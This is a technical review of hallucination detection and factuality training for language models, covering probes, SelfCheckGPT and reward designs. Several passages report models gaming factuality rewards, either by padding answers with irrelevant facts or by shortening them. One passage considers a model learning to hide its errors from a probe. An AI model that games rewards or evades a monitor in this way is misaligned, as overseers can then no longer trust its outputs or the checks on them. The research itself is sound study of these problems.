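A probe meant to check long text needs training labels from long text, even though labels for trivia answers cost much less than web searches. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes only on short answers and tested them on long ones. The AUC stayed about 0.10 below that of probes trained on long answers, however many short examples they added. Probes trained on long answers and tested on short ones lost less than 0.05.

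A probe attached to one model can check another model's answers if the first model processes the text. Its AUC is then typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's answers. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about equally well whether it was trained on labeled answers from Mistral or from Llama-3.1-8B, so a developer may not need to label a new model's answers.

Customers of a closed model can run its answers through an open model and probe the open model's hidden states. This requires a second pass over the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) applies this method to RAGTruth, including its GPT answers, and reports an AUC of 0.894. Each probe works only with the open model it was trained on, so replacing that model means extracting all the hidden states again, which takes less than an hour on one processor.

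Obeso and colleagues found in their tests that larger models made better detectors, and that all the probes did worse on text by larger models. They suggest that a small model may not have learned enough to recognize that an obscure statement by a large one is correct. A customer who checks a leading commercial model with a small open one would have both a weaker detector and text that is harder to check.

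### What 70% recall means in use

Obeso and colleagues do not consider their probes reliable enough to deploy. On long answers, the best ones find about 70% of hallucinated entities at a false positive rate of 10%. If an answer had 50 entities and ten were wrong, such a probe would find seven of the errors and wrongly flag four correct entities. If only two were wrong, it would find one or two and wrongly flag about five correct entities.

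Researchers also tried stopping the model when the probe scored a token too high and having it say that it did not know. On SimpleQA, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. Wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell by more than half, from 21% to 10%.

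A probe can also be useful when users don't see its output. *Features as Rewards* (2026), for example, uses probes that detect hallucinated entities to supply rewards in training.

### Cheaper labels

Later work has tried to reduce the cost of labelling by starting from questions with known answers. For *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had Llama-2-7B answer questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD v2, a collection in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They labelled the results in two ways:

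- A program accepted an answer that contained the reference answer or closely resembled it. If the question was unanswerable, it accepted only a refusal.
- Mistral-7B, a small open model, read the passage, the question and the answer, and judged whether the passage supported the answer.

The probes were trained only on Mistral's verdicts, although the paper presents the combination of signals as its method. On 5,000 test answers, five probe designs reached AUCs between 0.744 and 0.858. The best design processed each layer's hidden states separately and then combined the layers. Running a probe added at most 7 milliseconds to the 4.3 seconds the model took to write an answer. Storage is a bigger burden, since each answer's hidden states occupy about 25 megabytes and the whole collection would need around 375 gigabytes.

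It is unclear how far these AUCs reflect real hallucinations, because Mistral also labelled the test answers. Comparing each answer with the reference answer gave an AUC of about 0.41, worse than guessing. The unanswerable questions, which have no reference answer, may have caused the low score, but it could also mean that the labels are faulty, since the comparison should work at least for answerable questions. Salehmohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are noisy and that their probes may not work on other models without new training.

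*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) uses a stream of questions about current events. The model answers each question twice, once with the evidence and once without, and a judge marks the spans that the evidence does not support. The evidence comes with the questions, so developers can keep retraining the detector without human annotators. To make machine labels more reliable, *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* trains its detector on several critiques of each answer, all from the same critic model. This averages out random errors but can't remove a mistake that the critic makes every time.

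### Probes without labels

Other researchers dispense with outside labels entirely. In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) train a probe on a model's own confidence. Their method, IRIS, asks Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step about whether a statement is correct and to state its confidence as a number. The probe, a small neural network, reads the hidden state at the end of this reasoning and learns to predict the stated confidence. Because many of these numbers are wrong, training blends each one with the probe's current prediction:

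target = β × stated confidence + (1 − β) × probe's prediction

where β lies between 0 and 1. The blend keeps the probe from fitting every mistaken number exactly.

Srey and colleagues tested the method on simple true or false statements (True-False), human-labelled ChatGPT answers to difficult questions (HaluEval2) and older models' continuations of Wikipedia articles (HELM). The table gives accuracy in percent.

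| Method | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama asked directly, with reasoning | 87.5 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| CCS, no labels | 63.2 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| MIND, automatic labels | 52.4 | 50.7 | 54.1 |
| IRIS, no labels | 90.4 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| IRIS features with true labels | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 |

CCS searches for a pattern in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. Many patterns other than truth could satisfy this condition. MIND cuts off a Wikipedia article, has a model continue it, and labels the continuation as hallucinated if its names differ from those in the original. It would therefore label the true statement "Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Davy Medal" as hallucinated if the article went on to mention something else. MIND was also at a disadvantage in this test because it normally uses the activations of the model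 that wrote the text.

The last two rows show how much worse a detector performs without labels. True labels add less than one point on the simple statements, but about six on HaluEval2 and nine on HELM. A model's confidence is a good guide to easy facts but is less reliable on difficult material, where a detector is most needed.

IRIS needs few examples. It reached 84.6% accuracy with 32 unlabelled statements from True-False, and 86.3% with 32 that Llama had written itself. Half of Llama's statements were supposed to be false, but one of the "false" examples in the paper, that Google's motto is "Don't be evil", was true for many years. IRIS evidently works despite some bad examples. But if a model is confidently wrong about a whole group of facts, the probe will learn from the model's stated confidence to accept those errors as true. Srey and colleagues also tested only single statements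 with clear truth values, so the results do not show how IRIS would handle a long answer.

### Failures on new data

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies hallucinations. Errors in RAGTruth are concentrated in venue descriptions, one of its three tasks. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* therefore tested a rule that flags every venue description and nothing else. On answers from Llama-2-7B, the rule got an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for ReDeEP, a leading detector based on activations. Within individual tasks, ReDeEP scored between 0.40 and 0.64. A linear probe could detect perfectly from the activations whether the prompt contained the structured data used for venue descriptions, so a detector trained on all three tasks can easily learn this shortcut. *Grounding Probes* acknowledges the same problem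 but reports a smaller effect. Its AUC falls from 0.894 to 0.859 when calculated for each task and then averaged.

Probes can perform much worse on subjects they weren't trained on. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports that probes on hidden states lost 0.299 of AUC outside their training domain. The paper's own probe, which reads how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens, lost 0.131. On new data, that probe was only 0.001 better than a plain average of the same attention measurements, which requires no labels. Measures computed without training can also perform poorly across domains. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), two such measures separated right from wrong answers well in most single domains, but their AUCs were only 0.57 and 0.60 when the domains were mixed.

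Some results are better. *ICR Probe* (2025) kept an AUC of at least 0.66 on unseen datasets. The linear probes in *HACK* (2025) lost less than 5% when the researchers changed the style of prompt used to induce errors, though a new prompt style is a much smaller change than a new subject. Srey and colleagues report that IRIS lost an average of 3.1% between datasets and 10.5 points in the worst case.

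A probe may fail on new material because the activations no longer distinguish true from false, or because they distinguish them differently. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) supports the second explanation for a change of task. Probes trained on one task failed on long answers from another, but new probes trained on the second task did well. In that case, a few labels from the new domain may be enough to adapt a probe. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that a simple linear probe adapts quickly to a new dataset without full retraining.

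The first explanation fits other cases. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos, rearranging the words or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so the probes did not have to generalize to new wording. The probes' AUC still fell as the wording became less like the model's typical training text, even for questions that the model had answered correctly. This drop should matter less for a probe applied to its own model's fluent output than for one applied to text from elsewhere.

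Probes may be unable to detect some errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, true or not. A model that has often seen a scientist's name together with a city may give that city as her birthplace in much the same way as it would recall the right one. Detectors that read the activations of LLaMA models had AUCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69 on such errors. Web-checked labels can mark these answers as wrong, but a probe can learn from the labels only if the activations differ from those behind correct answers.

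## Finetuning a model to hallucinate less

A detector checks a model's answers but doesn't change the model. Developers can also use the detector's verdicts to train the model, in the hope that it will make fewer false statements. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, did this with two sources of labels, Wikipedia and a model's own confidence. The rest of the training was the same for both, so their results show roughly how much the outside evidence contributed.

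### From sampled answers to preference pairs

Tian and colleagues worked with the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's open models Llama-1 and Llama-2. They chose 355 well-known people and 200 common medical conditions, all with Wikipedia pages, and kept 59 of the people and 50 of the conditions for testing. For training, Llama-1 wrote ten short biographies of each remaining person, 2,960 in total. It also wrote six answers to each of six questions about each remaining condition, such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?", for a total of 5,400 answers. At $4 per biography, the rate paid to raters in the FActScore study, checking the training biographies by hand would have cost about $11,800.

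A program scored every answer. GPT-3.5 first split the answer into atomic claims. For the Wikipedia labels, a small model finetuned for fact-checking then decided whether the relevant article supported each claim. The answer's score, called its FActScore, was the share of its claims that the article supported.

The confidence labels took more steps:

1. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question. The wording had to be precise, because a model asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might split its answers between the cello and basketball.
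2. Llama-1 answered the question 20 times.
3. A program grouped answers that contained the same words, apart from common ones such as "the".
4. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group, and the score of the whole text was the average over its claims.

This score measures how consistently the model answers the question, regardless of whether the claim agrees with the most common answer. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist, and Llama-1 answers "cello" 18 times out of 20, the false claim scores 0.9. The method can still work on average if models make most of their errors on questions they answer inconsistently.

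Tian and colleagues then compared all the answers to the same prompt, two at a time, and marked the one with the higher score as better. Ten biographies for each prompt make 45 pairs and six medical answers make 15, and each task had a little over 13,000 pairs in total before ties were removed. Every remaining pair counted equally, whether its scores were 0.80 and 0.81 or 0.20 and 0.90.

Training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate all the sampled answers, good and bad, which is called supervised finetuning. It then learned from the pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which reduces

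loss = −log σ(β log[π(better) / π₀(better)] − β log[π(worse) / π₀(worse)])

π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and σ is the same function that converts a probe's output into a probability. The constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At first both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

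### What Wikipedia added

The table gives the average number of correct and wrong claims per test answer, and the share of claims that were wrong. "Before" refers to the model with only supervised finetuning.

| Model and labels | Biographies: correct / wrong | Error rate | Medical answers: correct / wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, before | 13.8 / 12.2 | 43.2% | 10.8 / 6.3 | 37.0% |
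| Llama-1, Wikipedia | 14.8 / 3.8 | 18.8% | 10.9 / 4.5 | 29.3% |
| Llama-1, confidence | 10.6 / 2.9 | 21.7% | 12.3 / 6.9 | 35.8% |
| Llama-2, before | 12.2 / 5.2 | 29.9% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 36.5% |
| Llama-2, Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 10.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 21.7% |
| Llama-2, confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 15.4% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 29.6% |

Training on confidence cut the error rate in biographies by about half, while training on Wikipedia labels cut it by 56% for Llama-1 and 65% for Llama-2. On medical questions, training on confidence cut the error rate by only 3% for Llama-1 and 19% for Llama-2, compared with 21% and 41% for training on Wikipedia labels. The models trained on Wikipedia labels also stated more correct facts than before on both tasks, whereas those trained on confidence stated fewer in their biographies.

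The comparison somewhat favours the models trained on Wikipedia labels, because FActScore supplied those labels and also graded all the models. As a check, Tian and colleagues paid people to count the errors in Llama-1's answers, using the relevant Wikipedia articles. The raters found that training on Wikipedia labels raised accuracy on biographies from 58.2% to 84.6%, about the same gain that FActScore showed. On medical answers, the raters found a gain of 18 points and FActScore showed 27, so some of the apparent improvement probably came from the model learning to produce answers that FActScore rates highly. Tian and colleagues report no human check of the models trained on confidence.

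Confidence labels also took a lot of computation and relied partly on other models. A biography with 26 claims, the average for Llama-1 before preference training, requires 520 short answers, and the whole training set requires about 1.5 million. Llama-1 supplied the confidence scores even when Llama-2 was the model being trained, and GPT-3.5 extracted the claims and wrote the questions. In a version without GPT-3.5, the model instead rewrote the names, dates and other entities in its original text several times. With this version, 69% of the claims in biographies were correct, compared with 84% with GPT-3.5, but the medical results were the same.

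### Errors that remain after training

A developer who finetunes a model to hallucinate less does all the checking before deployment. Afterwards the model answers at its usual speed, without searches or extra samples, and more answers do not add to the cost of checking. This suits a developer whose model will write millions of answers. It is of little use to most customers of a closed model, because they cannot retrain it.

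However, a finetuned model doesn't mark the errors it still makes. The best Llama-2 biographies still contained two wrong claims out of 19 on average. A hospital or law firm that has to verify every statement would still need a detector or a human reader to look for these rarer errors.

The checker's faults also have wider effects in training than in detection. The FActScore estimator rejects some true claims because the evidence is on a Wikipedia page it doesn't search. A reviewer can dismiss such a false alarm in detection, but training on it teaches the model to leave those facts out. If the labels come from the model's own confidence, an error it makes consistently earns a high score, so training may make that error more common. Once a developer has trained a model on a checker, the model's score on that checker is weaker evidence of quality.

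### Training that increases hallucination

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual finetuning that turns a language model into an assistant fails to improve its accuracy and often leads to more false statements. It traced part of the problem to training on facts or texts that were new to the model. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) studied the same effect, and later researchers cite both papers as reasons to avoid unfamiliar material. A plausible explanation is that training a model to give confident answers it could not have known teaches it to answer confidently whether or not it knows the answer. Finetuning on correct reference texts to reduce hallucination could therefore increase it. Tian and colleagues avoided this by training the models on answers written by a similar model.

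Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. The model writes answers, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those with high rewards. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0, so a guess could never earn less than a refusal.

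After training, the models rarely refused to answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. In one altered problem, somebody erases one number from a set of consecutive whole numbers, the rest average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. In the original problem the numbers start at 1, so the answer is 7. The altered version leaves out that detail and has no single solution, but the trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

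The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but its accuracy on ordinary school problems fell from 90% to 85%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed at 10% and needed 30% unanswerable problems to learn the same behaviour.

Shi and colleagues also report that the new caution carried over to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from refusing 9% of a set of unanswerable ones, such as where all aliens are located, to refusing 99%. However, they tested answerable questions only in maths, so their results don't rule out that the model had started to refuse factual questions in general. A language model also wrote their unanswerable problems, and about 13% of a checked sample were faulty.

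Larger reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, show a similar pattern. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore, the web-based checker, to compare two of them with related models that do not reason at length. They found no support for 55% of DeepSeek-R1's claims, compared with 45% of DeepSeek-V3's, and for 62% of QwQ-32B's, compared with 49% of Qwen2.5-32B's. They suspect that reinforcement learning for the reasoning models focused on maths and code and neglected facts. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes rewarding a model for each reasoning step that is supported by supplied evidence, as well as for a correct final answer.

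### Rewards for saying less

A model can raise its FActScore by writing less, so training on such a score may make it write less. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, Llama-1's biographies shrank from 26 claims to 19 after training with Wikipedia labels and to 14 after training with confidence labels.

Rewarding the number of correct claims can lead to padding instead. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked one of their early models who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. They therefore combined three terms:

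reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims that VeriScore extracts, and F is the number it finds supported. The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third relies on a language model's judgement of which answer is better. The weights λ and μ set the balance among the three. The 1 in T + 1 prevents division by zero, but it also penalizes very short answers. An answer with one claim, which is supported, scores 0.50 for accuracy, while an answer with fifty claims, all supported, scores 0.98.

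They trained Llama-3.1-8B with different versions of this reward. The results are averages over six sets of questions, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported per answer | Unsupported per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
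| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second reward did best on factuality alone, giving the most accurate answers and nearly the most detailed. But GPT-4o preferred these answers least often, because the model had filled them with general facts of little relevance to the question. DPO had the same weakness. It reached 67.8% accuracy, almost as high as the main version of the new method, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

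All these accuracy figures come from VeriScore, which also supplied the training reward, although it ran on different models for training and evaluation. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check the answers, because of the cost. VeriScore was also unreliable on the research reports in the DeepFact study, so the method might not work in specialist fields.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. An answer earns 1 if a judge model finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved web passages, and 0 otherwise. Without partial credit, a model can't compensate for an error by adding safe facts. But longer answers are riskier. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims is free of errors 60% of the time, and one with thirty claims only 21%.

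"I don't know" also earns 1, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing every question. A penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities is meant to prevent this. In one experiment with a weak penalty, the model started to write short, uninformative answers, and a penalty three times as strong stopped this behavior. Chen, Asai and colleagues also ended training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability.

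With these safeguards, Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, and the model declined to answer 55% of the questions. The published figures imply that its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe to interrupt Llama-3.3-70B, correct answers fell by half, though the model and the questions were different.

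Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried VeriScore as the reward. It cut errors in long-form answers from 62% of claims to 41%, almost as much as the yes-or-no reward, which cut them to 38%. But it also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures the general quality of answers, from 54.7 to 42.2, while the yes-or-no reward lowered it only to 53.9. They conclude that continuous scores are easier to exploit. The VeriScore reward in this comparison appears to lack the preference term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found necessary to prevent such exploitation, so the test does not show that a yes-or-no reward beats the full formula with that term. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both kinds of reward as baselines for a newer method and adds terms for detail and relevance to the VeriScore version.

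The yes-or-no reward also misses invented details that no retrieved page mentions, because its judge checks only for contradictions. FActScore and VeriScore count such details as unsupported. The omission matters most for obscure subjects, since few pages could contradict an invented detail.

### The cost of checking during training

Tian and colleagues checked a fixed set of answers once, before training began. The newer methods use online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and the program has to score them immediately. This keeps the training examples close to the model's current mistakes but takes far more checking. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used about 3,900 prompts in this stage, with four answers to each. If those answers were as long as the ones in the test, VeriScore had to check more than 600,000 claims.

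The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check each answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, but their version occupied 32 of the 72 high-end GPUs used in this stage. Chen, Asai and colleagues searched the web only once per prompt, before training, and stored up to ten pages, though these may not cover everything the model later writes. Their judge read the whole answer in one pass instead of claim by claim, which let them score two to four times as many answers in the same time as with VeriScore.

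*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes web search from training. It prepares a checklist of important facts for each question in advance, and a separate reward model estimates whether the answer's claims are true. The reward also reflects how many facts on the checklist the answer covers, which discourages short answers.

*Features as Rewards* replaces the judge with probes. Researchers at the company Goodfire had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, label answers from Google's open model Gemma-3-12B, then trained probes on the labels. During Gemma's training, one pair of probes finds a suspicious entity in an answer. Gemma then has to keep, withdraw or correct it, and a second pair of probes rates withdrawals and corrections. The researchers put the cost of computing these rewards for the first 300 training steps at $3,818, excluding the web-checked labels used to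 train the probes. They estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064.

The headline 58% reduction in hallucinations requires running the probes alongside the trained model. On its own, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original. Correcting the flagged entities added another 13 points. The remaining 35 came from inserting the corrections as the model wrote its answer, which reduced hallucinations in the rest of the text. The full system also generated 32 possible corrections for each flagged entity and kept the best. It is therefore largely a detector with a repair step, and using it still requires running the probes and generating the extra samples.

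On its own, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not reduced its errors by saying less. A model trained against a probe might also learn to make its errors harder for the probe to detect. The researchers tried to prevent this by computing the training rewards from the activations of the original Gemma. They saw no sign of evasion but don't rule it out with longer training. Gemini labelled the probes' training data and also graded the final answers, so the reported gains may partly reflect Gemini's own mistakes.

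### Errors that people fail to notice

Fewer errors do not necessarily make the remaining ones easier to find. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, studied this with models that answer questions about images. They showed 65 volunteers false statements about pictures. Five people judged each statement, and each had 20 seconds to do so. An error was "obvious" if at least four of the five caught it, such as a description of a cloudy sky as clear. It was "elusive" if at most two caught it, or if three did but the group was slow. One elusive error was calling a boat wooden when its material is hard to make out in the picture.

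Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers, helped more with obvious errors. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's accuracy rose from 53% to 81% on questions about obvious errors and from 33% to 57% on questions about elusive ones. If the test had the same mix of obvious and elusive errors as the whole collection, questions about elusive errors went from about 48% of the model's mistakes to 59%.

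Pang and colleagues then changed the reward so that a wrong answer cost more when people tended to miss the error:

reward = 1 for a correct answer, −k(1 − a) for a wrong one

Here a is the share of volunteers who judged the statement correctly, and the program adjusts k during training to keep the total penalty near a chosen limit. With this reward, accuracy rose to 65% on the elusive questions and 82% on the obvious ones. In the other two models tested, it improved accuracy on elusive questions by 6 and 10 points over ordinary reinforcement learning.

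In a separate test, ten people judged 100 false sentences from each version of the LLaVA model without knowing which version had written them. They caught 70% of the original model's errors, taking about 12 seconds per sentence. They caught a larger share of the errors from the model trained with the new reward, and did so faster. This is early evidence, because the test covered only ten participants and one model. The reward also depends on human judgements of each training question, the kind of expense that automatic checkers were supposed to avoid.

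## SelfCheckGPT and checking a model against its own samples

Tian and colleagues produced their confidence labels for training by asking a model the same question 20 times and measuring how often it gave the same answer. In *SelfCheckGPT*, published earlier in 2023, Manakul, Liusie and Gales used repeated answers to detect hallucinations directly. They presented their method as the first hallucination detector that needs no outside database and also works on models whose internals are hidden.

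### The case for zero-resource detection

Manakul and colleagues saw a drawback in each of the alternatives to SelfCheckGPT. A fact-checking system can judge a claim only against its database, and nobody can maintain a database for every use of a language model. Token probabilities show where a model was uncertain, but ChatGPT's interface did not provide them. Probes need labels as well as access to the model's internals, so the researchers considered them less practical and left them out of their comparison.

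Even when a user can see only a model's text, enough of it can reveal the model's uncertainty. SelfCheckGPT gives the example of a model continuing the words "Lionel Messi is a". Messi appears often in its training data, so the model gives "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many jobs are about equally likely. If the user asks for 20 continuations of each, nearly all of those about Messi will agree, while those about Smith will name a variety of jobs. Repeated sampling therefore gives a rough estimate of the probabilities the user can't see.

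### Scoring a sentence against 20 samples

The model first writes the answer to be checked, using a temperature of zero so that it chooses likely words instead of picking at random. It then answers the same prompt 20 more times at a temperature of 1.0 so that the samples differ. A program splits the main answer into sentences and scores each one by how poorly the samples agree with it. In most versions, the score runs from 0 (consistent) to 1 (probably hallucinated).

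The prompting variant shows a language model one sample and one sentence, and asks whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. With N samples, the score of sentence i is the average

S(i) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

where xₙ is the value for sample n. Suppose a biography of a little-known engineer contains the sentence "She studied in Leeds". Six of the 20 samples also place her studies in Leeds, so the judge answers "Yes" six times and "No" 14 times, and the score is 14/20, or 0.7.

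The language-inference variant replaces the judge with a much smaller classifier. Given two texts, the classifier produces one number for each of three possibilities: the first text implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). SelfCheckGPT discards the neutral number and converts the other two, z_e for entailment and z_c for contradiction, into a probability:

P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

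The sentence's score is the average of this probability over the samples.

The two variants differ in how they score samples that don't mention the fact being checked. Suppose that, of the 14 samples that don't support the sentence about Leeds, eight name another city and six never mention the engineer's studies. The prompting variant gives all 14 a value of 1 because none of them supports the sentence. In the inference variant, the eight contradictory samples might each get about 0.98 and the six supporting samples about 0.02. If the classifier rates entailment and contradiction as equally unlikely for the six samples that omit the studies, those get 0.5 each, and the sentence scores about 0.55 instead of 0.7. The prompting variant can therefore give a high score to a true detail that the model has learned but seldom includes in a short biography.

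The other three variants measure agreement in simpler or more roundabout ways:

- The BERTScore variant finds the most similar sentence in each sample, using embeddings of the words, and averages the similarities. A low average gives a high score.
- The question-answering variant writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. A second model answers them once from the main answer and once from each sample, and the score rises with the number of mismatches.
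- The n-gram variant counts how often words, or short runs of words, occur in the samples and the main answer together. Its best version looks only at the rarest single word in the sentence, since a name that appears in no sample is probably invented.

### 160 judgements for eight sentences

The passages in the test had eight sentences on average. Checking a passage of that length with the prompting variant requires the model to write 20 more passages and the judge to answer 160 yes-or-no questions. Manakul and colleagues call this variant "quite computationally heavy" and suggest that the inference variant may be the most practical.

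The SelfCheckGPT paper estimates that judging all 1,908 test sentences against 20 samples cost about $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT, or 84 and 8 cents per passage. Writing the samples with GPT-3 would have added about 7 cents per passage at the listed price, bringing the total to roughly 16 cents even with ChatGPT as the judge. Zhao and colleagues later measured 2.1 cents per answer for the FActScore estimator, which consults Wikipedia, and 6.7 cents for their own checker, which also searches the web. This comparison is rough because the prices come from different years and models, but a check evidently isn't cheap just because it uses no outside evidence.

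The amount of text the judge processes grows faster than the length of the answer. With 20 samples, doubling a passage from 8 sentences to 16 raises the number of judgements from 160 to 320. Each judgement also involves a sample twice as long, so the judge processes about four times as much text. The waiting time need not grow as quickly, because the samples are independent and a developer can request them all at once.

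Using fewer samples saves money with a modest loss of accuracy. With ChatGPT as the judge, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's passage scores and the human scores fell from 0.78 with 20 samples to 0.76 with four. But averaging over a passage hides much of the noise in the scores of single sentences. Even with 20 samples, a sentence that scores 0.7 could easily score 0.5 or 0.9 with a new set.

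### The test on GPT-3's biographies

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and labelled each of the 1,908 sentences by hand. They found major inaccuracies in 39.9% of the sentences, meaning these were entirely invented, and minor inaccuracies in 33.1%, and they rated the remaining 27.0% accurate.

Two people labelled 201 of the sentences. Their kappa was 0.595 for the three classes and 0.748 when major and minor inaccuracies were combined into one class. If those sentences had the same mix of labels as the rest, the raters chose the same class about 73% of the time and agreed on whether a sentence was accurate about 90% of the time. When they disagreed, the harsher label was used.

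The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which is the average precision over all levels of recall. Even random guessing scores 72.96 out of 100 here, because that is the percentage of sentences that are inaccurate. The second column below covers a harder task, finding entirely invented sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not entirely made up. The last column shows the correlation with human scores for whole passages.

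| Method | Inaccurate sentences | Invented sentences, harder task | Whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 72.96 | 29.72 | – |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, average | 83.21 | 38.89 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, least likely token | 87.51 | 35.88 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 85.63 | 41.04 | 0.65 |
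| SelfCheckGPT, language inference | 92.50 | 45.17 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 93.42 | 53.19 | 0.78 |

On the main task, the prompting variant covers about 76% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, and the inference variant about 72%. The average token probability covers 38%. The other three variants all score lower on this task than a method that just uses GPT-3's least likely token. Manakul and colleagues write that every variant correlates "far better" with human judgements of passages than the other methods do, but the BERTScore variant is ahead by less than 0.01.

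When a model's probabilities are hidden, one could run its text through an open model and use that model's probabilities instead, but this worked poorly. The average token probability under LLaMA-30B scored 75.43 on the main task, barely above guessing, and several other open models scored lower. This is probably because a substitute model also assigns low probability to unfamiliar phrasing, whether or not the sentence is true.

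On the harder task, the prompting variant scores only a third of the way from guessing to perfect. This task leaves out the 32 passages that GPT-3 invented completely. Those passages contain more than a third of all the entirely invented sentences, and they are probably the easiest to catch because almost nothing in them recurs in the model's other samples. The harder task also requires telling major inaccuracies from minor ones, and the human raters often disagreed about which were which.

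Manakul and colleagues also tested the method with outside evidence, replacing the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The prompting variant then scored 93.59 on the main task, almost the same as before, but rose from 53.19 to 65.26 on the harder one, and its correlation for whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. It also took far less computation, because an eight-sentence passage now needed eight judgements and no extra samples. A suitable reference text is therefore the better choice if one exists.

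The case for SelfCheckGPT depends on subjects that have no reference text to check against, but its test included no such subjects. Every subject had a Wikipedia article, and the articles came from the longest fifth of the source collection, which excluded very obscure subjects. Min and colleagues tried a check based on SelfCheckGPT on people of all levels of fame, and it did much worse than the same judge did with Wikipedia passages.

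### The labels it still needs

Manakul and colleagues define "zero-resource" as using no external database, which still allows labelled data, and some of the variants use it. The inference classifier was trained on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labelled for entailment and contradiction. The question-answering variant uses models finetuned on reading-comprehension datasets. The prompting variant needs a capable general model, and the weaker models they tried, including LLaMA, could not perform the check. Only the n-gram variant needs nothing beyond the samples.

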